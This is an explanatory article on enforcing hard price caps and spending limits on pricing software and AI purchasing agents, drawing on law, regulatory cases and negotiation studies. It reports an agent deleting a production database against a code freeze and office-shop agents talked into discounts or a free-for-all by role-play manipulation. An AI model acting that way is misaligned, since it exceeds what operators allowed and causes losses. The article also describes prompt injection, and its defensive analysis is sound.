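# Can price caps and other hard limits on automated decisions be enforced reliably?

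## What a hard guardrail is and when it holds

Many companies now let software set prices, buy goods and make payments. In algorithmic pricing, a program adjusts a price by itself, using data such as demand, competitors' prices, stock levels or what the company knows about the customer, according to Texas McCombs' *Dynamic Pricing Can Optimize Profits but Alienate Customers*. Ride-hailing fares, for example, go up when many people want a car at once ("surge pricing"), and no employee checks the new fare before the rider sees it. Software can also buy. Amazon released an assistant called Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Its Auto Buy function can purchase a product automatically once the price reaches a target, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). One of Amazon's sample commands for its shopping software is "Buy this dress when it drops to $75."

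Some of the limits people put on such software are strict. In August 2026, during a state of emergency over wildfires, the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026), in *Rideshare Surge Pricing Prohibited During Governor’s Declared State of Emergency*, reminded ride companies that state rules forbid any fare above the company's base fare until the emergency ends. The $75 in the Amazon command is also a limit, which the shopper chooses.

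A *decision system* is a program that proposes a price, a purchase or a payment. It may be a large neural network or a simple formula. A *hard guardrail* is a limit that an automated decision must not cross, whatever the system would gain by crossing it. A *soft guardrail* warns, penalises or advises, and the system or a person can override it. A *price cap* is a hard guardrail that sets the highest price a system may charge or pay.

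*Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting the resources used by AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks), distinguishes hard from soft enforcement in a similar way. Soft enforcement consists of prompts that tell the agent how much of its budget remains, but the agent may ignore them. The software that runs the agent applies hard enforcement between actions, so it doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions. By this standard, an instruction in a prompt never to charge more than $60 is a soft guardrail, however firmly it is worded.

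The *enforcement point* is the place where software compares a proposed decision with the cap before the decision takes effect. A report that lists yesterday's overcharged customers is useful, but it doesn't enforce the cap because the charges have already been made. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) similarly describes guardrails for agents as monitors that block, rewrite or escalate a proposed action before it runs. It also warns that a checker may misjudge some of a policy's conditions. For instance, whether an email gives away a secret is a matter of interpretation. A price cap is about the easiest condition to check, because the software only has to compare two numbers.

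*Distribution shift* is a change in the situations a system handles from those its makers used to train, calibrate or test it, as when a pricing model trained on ordinary evenings has to set prices during a storm. An *update* is a deliberate change to any part of the system, such as a new version of the model, a new fare table or a rewritten checkout page. A check *fails closed* if decisions stop when it cannot run, and *fails open* if they go through anyway.

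### The simplest cap

One line of arithmetic is enough to state the simplest price cap:

executed price = min(proposed price, cap)

A *clamp* is a rule that replaces any value above a cap with the cap. It can be written as min(value, cap), where min returns the smaller of the two numbers.

Suppose a ride company caps the price of a trip at $60. During a storm, ride requests increase and the pricing model outputs $340. The enforcement point compares that price with the cap, and the company charges $60. On a quiet night the model outputs $22 for the same trip, and the rider pays $22 because it is below the cap.

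This works for every proposal, including ones nobody anticipated. The min function returns the proposal if it is at or below the cap and returns the cap otherwise, so the executed price cannot exceed the cap, wherever the proposal came from. The model may be setting prices during a storm for the first time, an engineer may have broken it with a bad update, or an outsider may have found a way to manipulate it. Even if it proposes $340 million, the company charges $60.

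A clamp enforces the limit however accurate the model is, whereas a model that has only learned to stay under the limit can still break it. *Your AI is already setting prices* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a fashion platform whose software made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. At that scale, a model that respected a limit in 99.9% of its decisions would still break it about 17 times a day, and there is no reason to expect 99.9% compliance to hold during a storm.

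Writers on AI agents have made the same argument for spending limits. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends deterministic limits, which always give the same result for the same input, so that an agent stays within bounds "even if it misinterprets the user's intent". *APEX* (2026), a system for controlling what agents pay for online services, uses a policy check to stop spending at a configured limit, because a buggy agent could otherwise use up a budget.

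A buyer needs a slightly different formula. A shopper with a $75 limit cannot clamp the price of a $90 dress to $75, because the shop will not sell it for that. Instead, the system buys if the price is at or below the cap and otherwise does nothing. This gives the same guarantee that no purchase exceeds the cap.

Neither version ensures a good price. If the model breaks and outputs $59 for a trip around the corner, the clamp lets that price through. The cap limits how large an overcharge can be, but it doesn't prevent prices that are too low.

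### What the guarantee depends on

The result is mathematically certain, but whether it matches what a customer actually pays depends on the system around the formula, particularly on five conditions.

1. **Every decision passes the check.** This breaks when a second route exists, such as a phone-booking tool that sends fares straight to billing.
2. **The checked number is the one the customer pays.** This breaks when a later step adds a fee or converts the currency.
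3. **The cap value is correct.** This breaks when somebody enters 6000, thinking in cents, and the software reads dollars.
4. **The decision system cannot change the cap.** This breaks when the model has permission to edit the file that holds the cap.
5. **The check fails closed.** This breaks when the software treats a missing answer as a yes.

(Where the checked number is itself an estimate, such as a forecast of the final bill, the guarantee covers only the estimate.)

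Engineers call it *complete mediation* when every decision must pass through the enforcement point before it can be executed. Its absence is easy to miss because the limit itself may be clearly visible. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The instruction never left the company that runs the agent, so the retailer saw only a valid login token that permits checkout, which the shopper may have authorised weeks earlier. Luitel proposes checking the rule at checkout, where the payment is made.

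The shirt example is hypothetical, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a real case with the same structure. In July 2025 an agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, after it had received and acknowledged the instruction not to touch production. Nothing between the agent and the database enforced the freeze. The paper proves spending bounds for agents, but it also reports a missing enforcement in its own software, found after the proofs were done. Everything an operator could inspect had looked correct. The two-case argument for min has the same limit, since a proof about the formula covers only the programs that actually call it.

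Choosing the right number for the check can also take some care. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*, a guide for businesses that issue payment cards through the company, contains a sample request that lists a single purchase as both 400 in US currency and 360 in British currency. If a programmer compares a cap of 380 with the wrong figure, the check gives the wrong result without raising an error.

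Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, handles later changes by tying the payment to one finished checkout. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the merchant signs the checkout, and the payment authorisation contains a hash of it, a short fingerprint computed from its text. If anyone alters the price afterwards, the hashes no longer match and the merchant must return an error. *AI-GRACE* (2026) includes a similar rule in a design for bank payments. The customer approves the payee, amount, currency and date together, and a change to these details requires a new approval.

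The same AP2 documentation defines the maximum of an allowed price range as a whole number of cents, but gives 100.50 as the example. Software that read this figure as cents would cap the purchase at about one dollar and refuse nearly everything, which the user would soon notice. The opposite error is worse, because someone who enters 10050 for a program that reads dollars has set a cap of $10,050, and the enforcement point will apply it.

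AP2 assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page, steers what the agent does. It therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker. The agent may draft the limits, but the user approves and signs them on a separate screen, and the software behind that screen must not hand any of its work to a language model. The merchant and the provider of the payment details must then check the purchase against the signed limits in deterministic code. If an agent changed the cap after the user signed it, the signature would become invalid. The agent can still get the draft wrong. If it turns "$100" into $1,000 and the user signs without reading, the later checks will not catch the error. AP2 is a specification, so it sets out what merchants must do but gives no evidence of how many comply.

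Failing closed is often a setting that somebody chooses. When someone makes a card purchase, Stripe can send the business a request and wait two seconds for a yes or no. If no answer arrives, Stripe approves or declines the purchase according to the business's settings. If the business never set up this check, Stripe approves without asking it. Stripe may also decline a purchase but be unable to reach the card network, which then approves it, and the merchant may still collect the money. A business with a correct cap and the strict setting could therefore still lose the guarantee because of a failure further along the payment chain.

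When the check is down, the strict setting declines even purchases well under the limit, which may be why a choice exists. Pulsetic's copy of a Stripe status notice, *Elevated Issuing API Errors* (2026), reports that businesses received no authorisation requests for 55 minutes on 17 July 2026 and saw declined transactions. Despite this drawback, the design in *AI-GRACE* blocks new bank payments whenever a required control is missing. A hard guardrail has to fail closed, because a cap that lapses whenever the check is down is only a soft limit.

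### Whether the cap is obeyed, and whether it does its job

A system can stay within a cap without achieving the cap's purpose, and people often confuse the two. In the storm example, the company obeyed the cap by charging $60. But if no driver will go out in that weather for a share of $60, the rider avoids the $340 fare but does not get home.

Before a blizzard in January 2015, Uber limited fares to 2.8 times the normal price in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, while Lyft limited its fares to double (Fortune, 2015). An opinion column in Fortune (2015) argued that 2.8 times might be too little to bring drivers onto the roads, but this was a guess made before the storm, without ride counts. Still, Uber warns riders in its notice about emergency caps to expect longer waits than usual.

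A cap may also not be in force when people want it. During a San Francisco storm in December 2014, riders complained of fares at 3.8 times the normal rate, and a taxi trade association accused Uber of breaking its word (METRO Magazine, 2014). Uber's policy was to cap fares in disasters and "relevant states of emergency", so whether it broke its word depends on whether the storm qualified, but riders paid the higher fares either way. After the New York subway shooting in April 2022, Uber switched off surge pricing in the area, capped prices across the city and offered to work on refunds for unintended charges (Fortune, 2022). A cap that starts when someone flags an emergency can't limit fares that riders accepted a few minutes earlier, though the company can refund them.

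On the buying side, Doctor of Credit's *Amazon Launches Auto Buy Feature (Auto Buy When Item Hits Set Price)*, a post on a personal-finance blog, raises the worry that sellers could lower a price in small steps so that each shopper pays the most they had agreed to. The blogger offers no evidence that any seller does this. If one did, every purchase would stay within its cap, but the shopper with the $75 limit would pay $75 for a dress that might have come down to $60 in an ordinary sale.

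Spending limits on agents raise the same issue. In its experiments, *APEX* cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, compared with payments made without policy checks, and 52.8% of requests succeeded. The paper attributes the low success rate to the policy intentionally blocking requests that would have exceeded the budget. That explanation is reasonable if the goal is to stay within the budget, but someone whose task needed the blocked requests might not consider the result a success.

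Managers, regulators or customers have to choose the level of a cap, because no enforcement method can determine it. A clamp enforces a badly chosen limit as reliably as a good one. Candelon and colleagues say that the algorithm behind Ticketmaster's much-criticised ticket prices worked as its makers designed it to, and that nobody had defined how far was too far.

The two questions also need different evidence. An auditor can check whether a company obeyed a cap by comparing the prices customers paid with the cap in force at the time. Whether the cap achieved its purpose is harder to audit, because some of the relevant events never produced a transaction. The Nevada Transportation Authority asks passengers to screenshot and report fares above the base rate. Those reports can reveal overcharging, but they will not include the people who opened the app during the fires and found no car.

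## Writing a price cap that a machine can check

The $60 cap on a storm fare doesn't give a programmer enough detail to write the comparison. A ride has several prices, so the programmer needs to know which of them to compare with 60, and in what currency. The programmer also needs to know whether the limit applies to every trip or only to the average, whether 60 is fixed or calculated from last month's fares, when the rule is on, and what the software should do with a proposed fare of $340. Someone has to settle these details in advance because the program will only run the comparison the programmer wrote, whereas a lawyer who finds a gap in the rule can ask what the cap is for.

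### Which price, and in what unit

A ride receipt may list a fare, a surge charge, a booking fee, a toll and a tax. Suppose a company caps the base fare at $20 and adds a $6 service fee. The model proposes a fare of $24, the clamp cuts it to $20, billing adds the fee, and the customer pays $26:

min(24, 20) + 6 = 26

The software has obeyed the cap as written. If the customer should never pay more than $20, the clamp has to come after the fee:

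min(24 + 6, 20) = 20

Now the company has to decide where the missing $10 comes from. If the fee stays at $6, the fare drops to $14, and a driver who earns a share of the fare gets less.

Capping the total has a drawback too, because an expensive toll road can use up most of the allowance. One workable wording caps everything the customer pays and lists the exceptions, such as taxes and tolls that the company passes on at cost. If the wording lists the capped items instead, any new fee falls outside the cap.

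Singapore had a cap of the second type. Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing company, took over Uber's business there in March 2018. The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS) ordered Grab to keep its base fares and maximum surge factor at or below their levels of 25 March 2018, except for certain pre-defined events, according to CCCS's *Public Consultation Paper* (2020). Riders could still pay more because the remedy did not cover rider discounts, as CCCS had explained at the proposal stage in its *Frequently Asked Questions for the Issuance of the Proposed Infringement Decision* (2018). A rider who used a voucher to pay S$7 for a S$10 trip would pay 43% more once the vouchers stopped, even if the base fare stayed the same.

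Adding a new fee was harder, presumably because the order also required Grab to keep its old pricing matrix. In 2020 Grab applied for permission to charge a platform fee, a third of which would go towards driver welfare, and CCCS (2020) asked the public for comments. The commission later lifted all the restrictions (Marketing-Interactive, *Grab SG free to implement fare changes after competition watchdog drops restrictions*).

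The unit also matters, both because dollars and cents can be mixed up and because a per-mile cap lets the total fare rise with distance. A cap of $3 per mile limits a five-mile trip to $15, but allows $27 if the driver takes a nine-mile route instead.

### Every trip or the average

A $20 cap on the average fare allows some fares far above $20. If nine riders pay $15 and the tenth pays $65, the fares total $200 and average $20, so the company complies with the cap even though the tenth rider pays more than three times that amount.

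An average is also awkward to enforce one trip at a time. A running average allows the $65 trip if it comes last but blocks it if it comes first, because the average is then $65. The text of the cap therefore has to define the period and the group of trips, and the software needs a record of the earlier ones. A regulator who worries about a company's general price level may reasonably prefer an average, but it offers little protection to someone who needs a ride when fares are high.

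### A fixed number or a multiple of an earlier price

A fixed $60 limit suits one route, but for a whole city, companies and regulators tend to cap a ratio. *Mining Open Datasets for Transparency in Taxi Transport in Metropolitan Environments* (2015) defines the surge multiplier of a route as its current price divided by its base price. It gives the base price of UberX, Uber's standard service, in New York as $2.15 per mile plus 40 cents per minute. At those rates, a six-mile trip that takes 20 minutes has a base price of $20.90, and a multiplier cap of 2.8 limits the price to $58.52. If snow slows the same trip to 50 minutes, the base price rises to $32.90 and the same cap allows a price of $92.12, which is 57% more.

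A *reference price* is the earlier or typical price from which software calculates a relative cap. The text must identify it by product, place and date, and the company must have a stored record of it. If the reference price is wrong, the cap is wrong by the same proportion.

It also matters whether the rule covers prices that customers see or only prices they pay. *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (2026), a simulation of robotaxi regulation, sets its threshold at 120% of reference fares and applies it to offered prices, so an excessive offer counts even if the traveller declines it. (The simulated regulator penalises these offers and doesn't block them, which makes the threshold a soft guardrail.)

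### When the cap applies, and what happens when it binds

Some price caps always apply, while others take effect only after an event such as a storm. Software can't determine on its own when a storm has become an emergency, so it needs a date, an area and a signal from someone with the authority to send it. The rule should also state how the cap ends, because otherwise the software may keep enforcing an emergency limit for months or lift it too early.

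A price cap takes effect when the proposed price is above it. The software can then charge the capped price, refuse the transaction or hold it until a person decides. If it charges the full price and refunds the difference later, the cap isn't a hard limit.

For the $60 ride, a complete text might look like this:

| Choice | Wording |
|---|---|
| Price | Everything the rider pays, except taxes and tolls that the company passes on at cost |
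| Unit | One completed trip, in US dollars and cents |
| Single or average | Each trip separately |
| Level | 60.00, a fixed number |
| When it applies | At all times, for pickups inside the city limits |
| When it binds | Charge 60.00 and store the fare the model proposed |

Caps that come out of law or negotiation usually leave something open.

### Uber's emergency ceiling in New York

New York's price-gouging law bans "unconscionably excessive prices" during "abnormal disruptions of the market", according to VentureBeat's *Under legal pressure, Uber moves to cap its prices during emergencies*. Neither phrase contains a number, but in July 2014 Uber and the state's Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman, agreed on a way to calculate a price cap. During a disruption, Uber would stay within the range of prices it had charged in the preceding 60 days, excluding the three highest, according to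 Associated Press' *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* (2014). The agreement took effect immediately and ran for three years, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*.

In emergencies, Uber's agreement with the New York attorney general allowed surge pricing up to the ceiling, as in the January 2015 blizzard. City A.M.'s *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* wrongly reported that Uber would no longer apply surge pricing in emergencies.

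The press gave two versions of the formula. In the Associated Press version, Uber leaves out the three highest *prices*. In VentureBeat's, fares must stay below those of the three highest-priced non-emergency *days*. Suppose that on New Year's Eve four riders paid 9.0, 8.8, 8.7 and 8.5 times the normal fare, and that the peaks on the next most expensive days were 5.0, 4.0 and 3.5. If Uber leaves out three prices, all three come from New Year's Eve, and the ceiling is 8.5. If it leaves out three days, the ceiling is 3.5. The second version makes far more sense as consumer protection, especially since Mediaite's *NYC Brokers Deal with Uber to Cap Surge Pricing, Warns Other Companies* reported surges of up to nine times the normal rate on nights like Halloween and New Year's. But a programmer who had only the Associated Press wording could easily build the first.

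The ceiling also depends on the service and on recent prices. Digital Trends reported that for another New York snowstorm, Uber capped UberX at 3.5 times the normal rate and its higher-end Uber Black at 2.8 times. Because the emergency limit is based on Uber's own recent prices, ordinary surges raise it. Four nights at five times the normal fare within the window would lift the ceiling to five. A company could surge on purpose to raise its limit, though there is no sign that Uber did.

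The accounts also differ on which services the policy covered. Associated Press listed four by name, while VentureBeat said it covered every Uber service with dynamic pricing. A service that Uber launched a year later would fall under the general description but not the list.

Uber could calculate the ceiling from its own trip records, but someone had to judge whether an event counted as an "abnormal disruption". The dispute about the San Francisco storm of December 2014 was over a similar question. In the snowstorm that Digital Trends covered, the cap began at 8 a.m. on a Saturday and lasted until the mayor declared the emergency over. Software can follow that rule if someone passes on the mayor's announcement.

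### California's 10% limit

Section 396 of California's Penal Code forbids sellers from raising the price of many consumer goods and services by more than 10% after an official has declared an emergency, according to the California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging*. A tarpaulin that sold for $30 before the declaration may sell for up to $33 afterwards. If a seller first offers an item after the declaration, there is no earlier price to compare, so the law caps the price at 50% above the seller's cost. A generator that cost the shop $400 may sell for up to $600.

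A shop with stable prices can program both rules in an afternoon, but the task is harder for a shop whose software changes prices all day. Suppose the tarpaulin sold for $28 in the morning and $34 at five o'clock, and the governor declared an emergency at six. The ceiling is $37.40 if it is based on the last price and $34.10 if it is based on the average of the two. The law firm Proskauer advises that sellers with more complicated pricing may have to calculate averages or other baselines, so the seller has to choose a baseline and may later have to defend it.

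Under the passage that Proskauer quotes, a seller whose costs have risen may exceed the ordinary limit if the new price is no more than 10% above the sum of its cost and the markup it customarily applied before the emergency. Suppose the shop used to buy the tarpaulin for $20 and add $10, and the supplier now charges $28. The shop's records support a customary markup of either $10, which makes the limit (28 + 10) × 1.1 = $41.80, or 50%, which makes it 28 × 1.5 × 1.1 = $46.20.

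Overlapping emergencies can make it unclear which date sets the reference price. During the COVID-19 pandemic, all of California was under a state of emergency that began on 4 March 2020, and some counties had declared their own. If every declaration set a new reference price, a 10% cap could let a $30 item rise to $33 after the first and $36.30 after the second. California amended the law to close potential loopholes involving the reference date, online sales and new products (Caseria, *Amended California Price Gouging Law Closes Potential Loopholes*).

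The statute has been used repeatedly since. The governor's proclamation of 7 January 2025 on the Los Angeles fires triggered it, according to the National Law Review's *Has California Imposed Nationwide Price Controls?* An online seller also has to answer the question in that title, by writing code that determines which sales a local emergency covers. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, publishes an official list of start and end dates on its page *Price Gouging*. The list gives 22 June 2026 as the end of the protections in six counties after the storms of late December 2025, and 7 June 2026 for Mono County after the Pack Fire.

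Software can look up the county and the date more easily than it can determine whether a wheelbarrow is among the "goods or services used for emergency cleanup" that the state lists. A cautious retailer can avoid the question by applying the 10% limit to its whole catalogue in the affected counties, though this would also cap some prices that the law doesn't.

Nevada's wildfire rule, which limits ride companies to their base fare, needs less data. It has no look-back period or percentage and amounts to a surge multiplier of 1. The programmer only has to know what "base fare" means. The regulator can't have meant the definition used in some fare tables, where it is the charge for starting a trip, before any miles or minutes.

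### Grab's fares in the Philippines

The Philippine Competition Commission (PCC) tried a more ambitious price cap when it cleared the same Grab–Uber deal in August 2018. Grab committed to keep fares within 22 percentage points of their level before Uber left, "using a statistical measure prescribed by the PCC", as commissioner Johannes Bernabe wrote in BusinessMirror's *Holding Grab by the horns* (2018). He added that fares on a significant portion of Grab's routes were already over the threshold.

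Another commissioner gave a simpler version in Crismundo's report for the Philippine News Agency, saying that if a trip had cost P100 before the deal and P180 after it, the price should return to about P100, or at most P120. Rappler reported that Grab's lawyer described the commitment as a promise not to raise fares by more than 22% over the previous year's.

Limiting an increase to 22 percentage points is different from limiting it to 22%. Crismundo described the commitment as one about deviations from the minimum fares that the transport regulator sets. Suppose fares on a route used to be 30% above that minimum. An increase of 22 percentage points would allow fares up to 52% above the minimum, while a 22% increase in the fare would allow up to 58.6% above it (1.30 × 1.22 = 1.586). If the minimum is P100, the limits are P152 and P158.60 respectively.

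Grab cut its surge limit to 1.8 times the regular fare to meet its commitments, Rappler reported. A clamp can enforce that limit on every trip, but it doesn't guarantee that Grab meets its commitments. If trips on a route typically had a multiplier of 1.2 before the deal, a week in which every trip had a multiplier of 1.8 would raise the average multiplier by half without any trip exceeding the limit.

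The commission relied on checks after the event. Grab nominated candidates for an outside monitor, the commission chose one, and Grab paid the bill. Crismundo put the expected bill at P12 million for the year. The job went to Smith & Williamson, an audit firm in London, according to Inquirer's *Grab must return P14M to riders, pay P2-M fine* (2019).

The monitors soon had trouble establishing the reference price. Bernabe told reporters in GMA News' *PCC slaps Grab with P6.5-M fine for filing incorrect data* that Grab did not have a complete record of its old pricing coefficients and had to reverse-engineer some of them, so he could not be sure that the figures matched what Grab's systems had originally captured. A cap based on past fares could be computed in principle, but the commission had accepted it before anyone confirmed that Grab had those fares on file.

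Fines for the first two monitoring quarters were P11.3 million and P7.1 million, according to BusinessWorld's *Grab told to refund excess charges*. The Philippine Competition Commission ordered refunds for the rest of the first undertaking. Its *PCC Case No. M-2018-001 Resolution* (2023) lists these refunds along with the breaches, counting each week in which fares on a monitored route broke the limit as one route-week.

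| Period in 2019 | Route-weeks in breach | Refund ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February to 10 May | 101 | P5.05 million |
| 11 May to 10 August | 283 | P14.15 million |
| 11 August to 31 October | 125 | P6.25 million |

Each refund comes to exactly P50,000 per route-week, so the totals do not measure how far fares exceeded the cap or how many riders paid them. The resolution treats the refund as a penalty. In Inquirer's *Grab riders may get refund before end of year*, Grab's lawyer estimated that the first P5 million would average only P1.50 per rider if split evenly.

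Grab said both sides found the route-by-route scheme "highly technical" and unsuited to market conditions, as quoted in Carmudi's *PCC slaps new fine vs Grab PH, Grab to comply*. From November 2019 a second undertaking replaced it with a cap on the system-wide monthly average fare, set at 22.5% above fares before the deal. The average is much easier to calculate, but as in the ten-trip example, cheap trips in one district can offset expensive ones in another. The 22.5% figure was a judgement, and Bernabe explained in BusinessWorld that it reflected inflation, traffic density and the effects of surges.

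The commission kept the cap rate confidential, according to Inquirer, so when fares rose sharply that December, riders could not tell from their fares whether Grab had broken the limit. Grab had agreed to print a fare breakdown on each receipt, but the breakdown didn't include a reference price. PCIJ, a Philippine centre for investigative journalism, later interviewed a mother whose fare for the school run had gone from about P270 to as much as P350, and who found nothing on the receipt to compare it with.

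The refund requirement also needed more precise wording. The undertaking required Grab to pay refunds "through GrabPay credits". Grab instead issued vouchers, which riders had to find on a rewards page and redeem in six steps, and reported that it had completed the refunds. By mid-2021 riders had received 24.16% of the P25.45 million. Grab argued that the orders didn't prescribe a particular mechanism. The Philippine Competition Commission disagreed and in January 2022 ordered Grab to credit riders automatically. By April the share had reached 73.80%. In February 2023 the commission fined Grab another P9 million: P6 million for the incomplete refunds and P3 million for reporting them as complete.

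## Leaving the cap to the model: instructions and training penalties

The easiest way to apply a cap is to give it to the decision system and rely on the system to comply. A company can write the cap into a language model's prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work. If the company trains the system itself, it can deduct points during training whenever the system exceeds the cap. In both cases, the program that proposes the price is also the only safeguard against exceeding the cap.

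### An instruction in the prompt

A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, calculating at each step how likely every possible next piece is, given all the text so far. The instruction "never pay more than $75" makes the reply "I'll take it for $90" much less likely, but not impossible. Nothing in the process compares 90 with 75 unless the model happens to write out the comparison, and even then the comparison only influences the text that follows, as the seller's messages also do. Most services also choose each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to either a refusal or a purchase.

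*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such an instruction fails. Language models bargained with each other over real cars, electronic devices and properties. Both sides were given the retail price, but only the seller was given the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with a language model. The buyer's prompt contained a budget and three instructions not to exceed it, one of which included the words "under any circumstances". Each of nine models acted as buyer against all nine as sellers, including itself, with 50 products and five budgets, for a total of about 2,250 negotiations per buyer.

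The data set includes a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. Its five budgets would be $32,394 (20% above retail), $26,995, $24,295.50 (halfway between retail and wholesale), $21,596 and $17,276.80 (20% below wholesale). With the lowest budget, any deal would make the buyer overspend or the seller take a loss, so at least one of them should walk away.

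| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller went below wholesale cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No buyer overspent with either of the two largest budgets, but these limits were easy to keep. For example, a buyer with $26,995 to spend on a car listed at $26,995 would have to pay more than the list price to overspend. These cases make up two fifths of the negotiations and lower the average overspending rates. Without them, o4-mini's rate would be about 5% and Qwen2.5-7B's nearly 20%.

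The experiment may also have missed some overspending. A language model extracted the price from the seller's messages and was instructed to ignore extras such as warranties. If a buyer with a budget of $16,000 accepted a car for $15,500 plus a $1,200 warranty, the purchase would count as within budget. A clamp likewise misses a booking fee that billing adds afterward.

Putting the cap in the prompt also meant that the buyer could reveal it to the seller. With the largest budget, several models paid more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues looked at some of these conversations and found that the buyer had often revealed its budget early, despite an instruction to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then moved its offers towards that number. A cap would not have stopped these purchases, because they were all within budget. But a check outside the model can enforce a limit that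 the model doesn't know and so can't reveal.

The researchers deliberately did not tune the prompts. They ran a simulation with no real money, and no software checked the agreed price against the budget before a sale went through.

### When the model has to work out the limit

Liang and Xu (2026) set a harder task in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. In their 9,840 negotiations, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be around 80 units or around 40. In the prompts, Liang and Xu tell each side to reject any contract on which it would expect to lose money. Each side therefore has to calculate its own limit on the payment.

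For the buyer, this takes more than multiplication. Suppose it expects demand of about 40 units, give or take 10, and the seller offers 40 units for $2,300. If all 40 sell, the buyer takes in $2,400 and earns $100. But demand will be below 40 about half the time, and when it is higher the buyer has no more units to sell. If demand follows a bell curve, the buyer will on average sell about 36 units, take in about $2,161, and lose about $139 on the contract.

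The main failure rates come from 2,160 negotiations in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of themselves. The three baseline models, from an earlier generation, agreed to loss-making contracts in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the mid-tier models and 0.0% for the flagship models.

Most of the failures came from two of the three baseline models, GPT-4o-mini (a rate of 36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The third, Gemini-2.5-Flash, had a rate of 2.9%. It and all six models in the higher tiers are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are not, but they are also the oldest models, so the experiment can't separate the effects of reasoning and age.

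In 109 of the 138 bad contracts, the buyer had overestimated its revenue. In the other 29, the seller accepted less than its production cost, which it could have calculated by multiplying the quantity by 30. In four contracts, GPT-4o-mini gave a price per unit where the form required the total payment. The researchers found these errors with a scan and corrected them. A purchasing system without such a scan could have recorded the price of one unit as the total payment for dozens.

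GPT-4o-mini had the best record of any buyer in the budget experiment, at 0.36%, but the worst in the contract experiment. The most likely reason is that it received the limit as a number in the first but had to calculate it in the second. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model will keep to a limit on another.

Liang and Xu conclude that instructions in a prompt are a sufficient safeguard for mid-tier and flagship models, but that baseline models need an outside check on the profit. Their own data give some reason to doubt that instructions are enough for flagship models. In another 1,440 negotiations, flagship models from different companies bargained with each other and agreed to three loss-making contracts. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three, although it had made no such contract with a copy of itself.

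The study left out the safeguards that surround real purchasing systems, such as approval rules, databases for checking costs and human sign-off, because the researchers wanted to measure how well the models bargain without help. The rates therefore describe the models alone. A company that uses the same models behind an approval step should see fewer bad contracts take effect.

### Anthropic's office shop

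Each of these negotiations lasted only a few rounds, and the other side was a program. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a language model set prices over many months for human customers, some of whom were trying to trick it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, known as Claudius, also chose the stock and answered customers in the office chat.

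Claudius was supposed to make money, but nothing stopped it from selling at a loss. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold some for less than it had paid. Anthropic reported that customers also talked it into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving items away. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

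For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also instructed it in the prompt to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. This usually led to higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic quotes. Anthropic considers the required procedures one of the most effective changes, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

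Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. Seymour Cash announced that it had to approve every financial decision and that no price could go below a 50% margin. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. The drop in discounts overstates the rule's success, however, because Seymour Cash granted Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the entire revenue from a sale.

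Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. A second model that approves the first one's decisions is therefore a weak independent check. It's also unclear how much of the shop's improvement came from better compliance, because employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

In mid-November 2025, a similar shop opened in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, as one of the journalists describes in a Hebrew article, Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*. The agent started with a budget of $1,000 and was eventually allowed to make single purchases of up to $80 on its own. It kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of people were in the chat. Then the newspaper let in almost 70 journalists. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent and persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending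 machine from 1962, after which it announced that everything was free. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and the shop had lost more than $1,000. The $80 limit applied to what the agent paid for goods, so it did not restrict the prices the agent charged.

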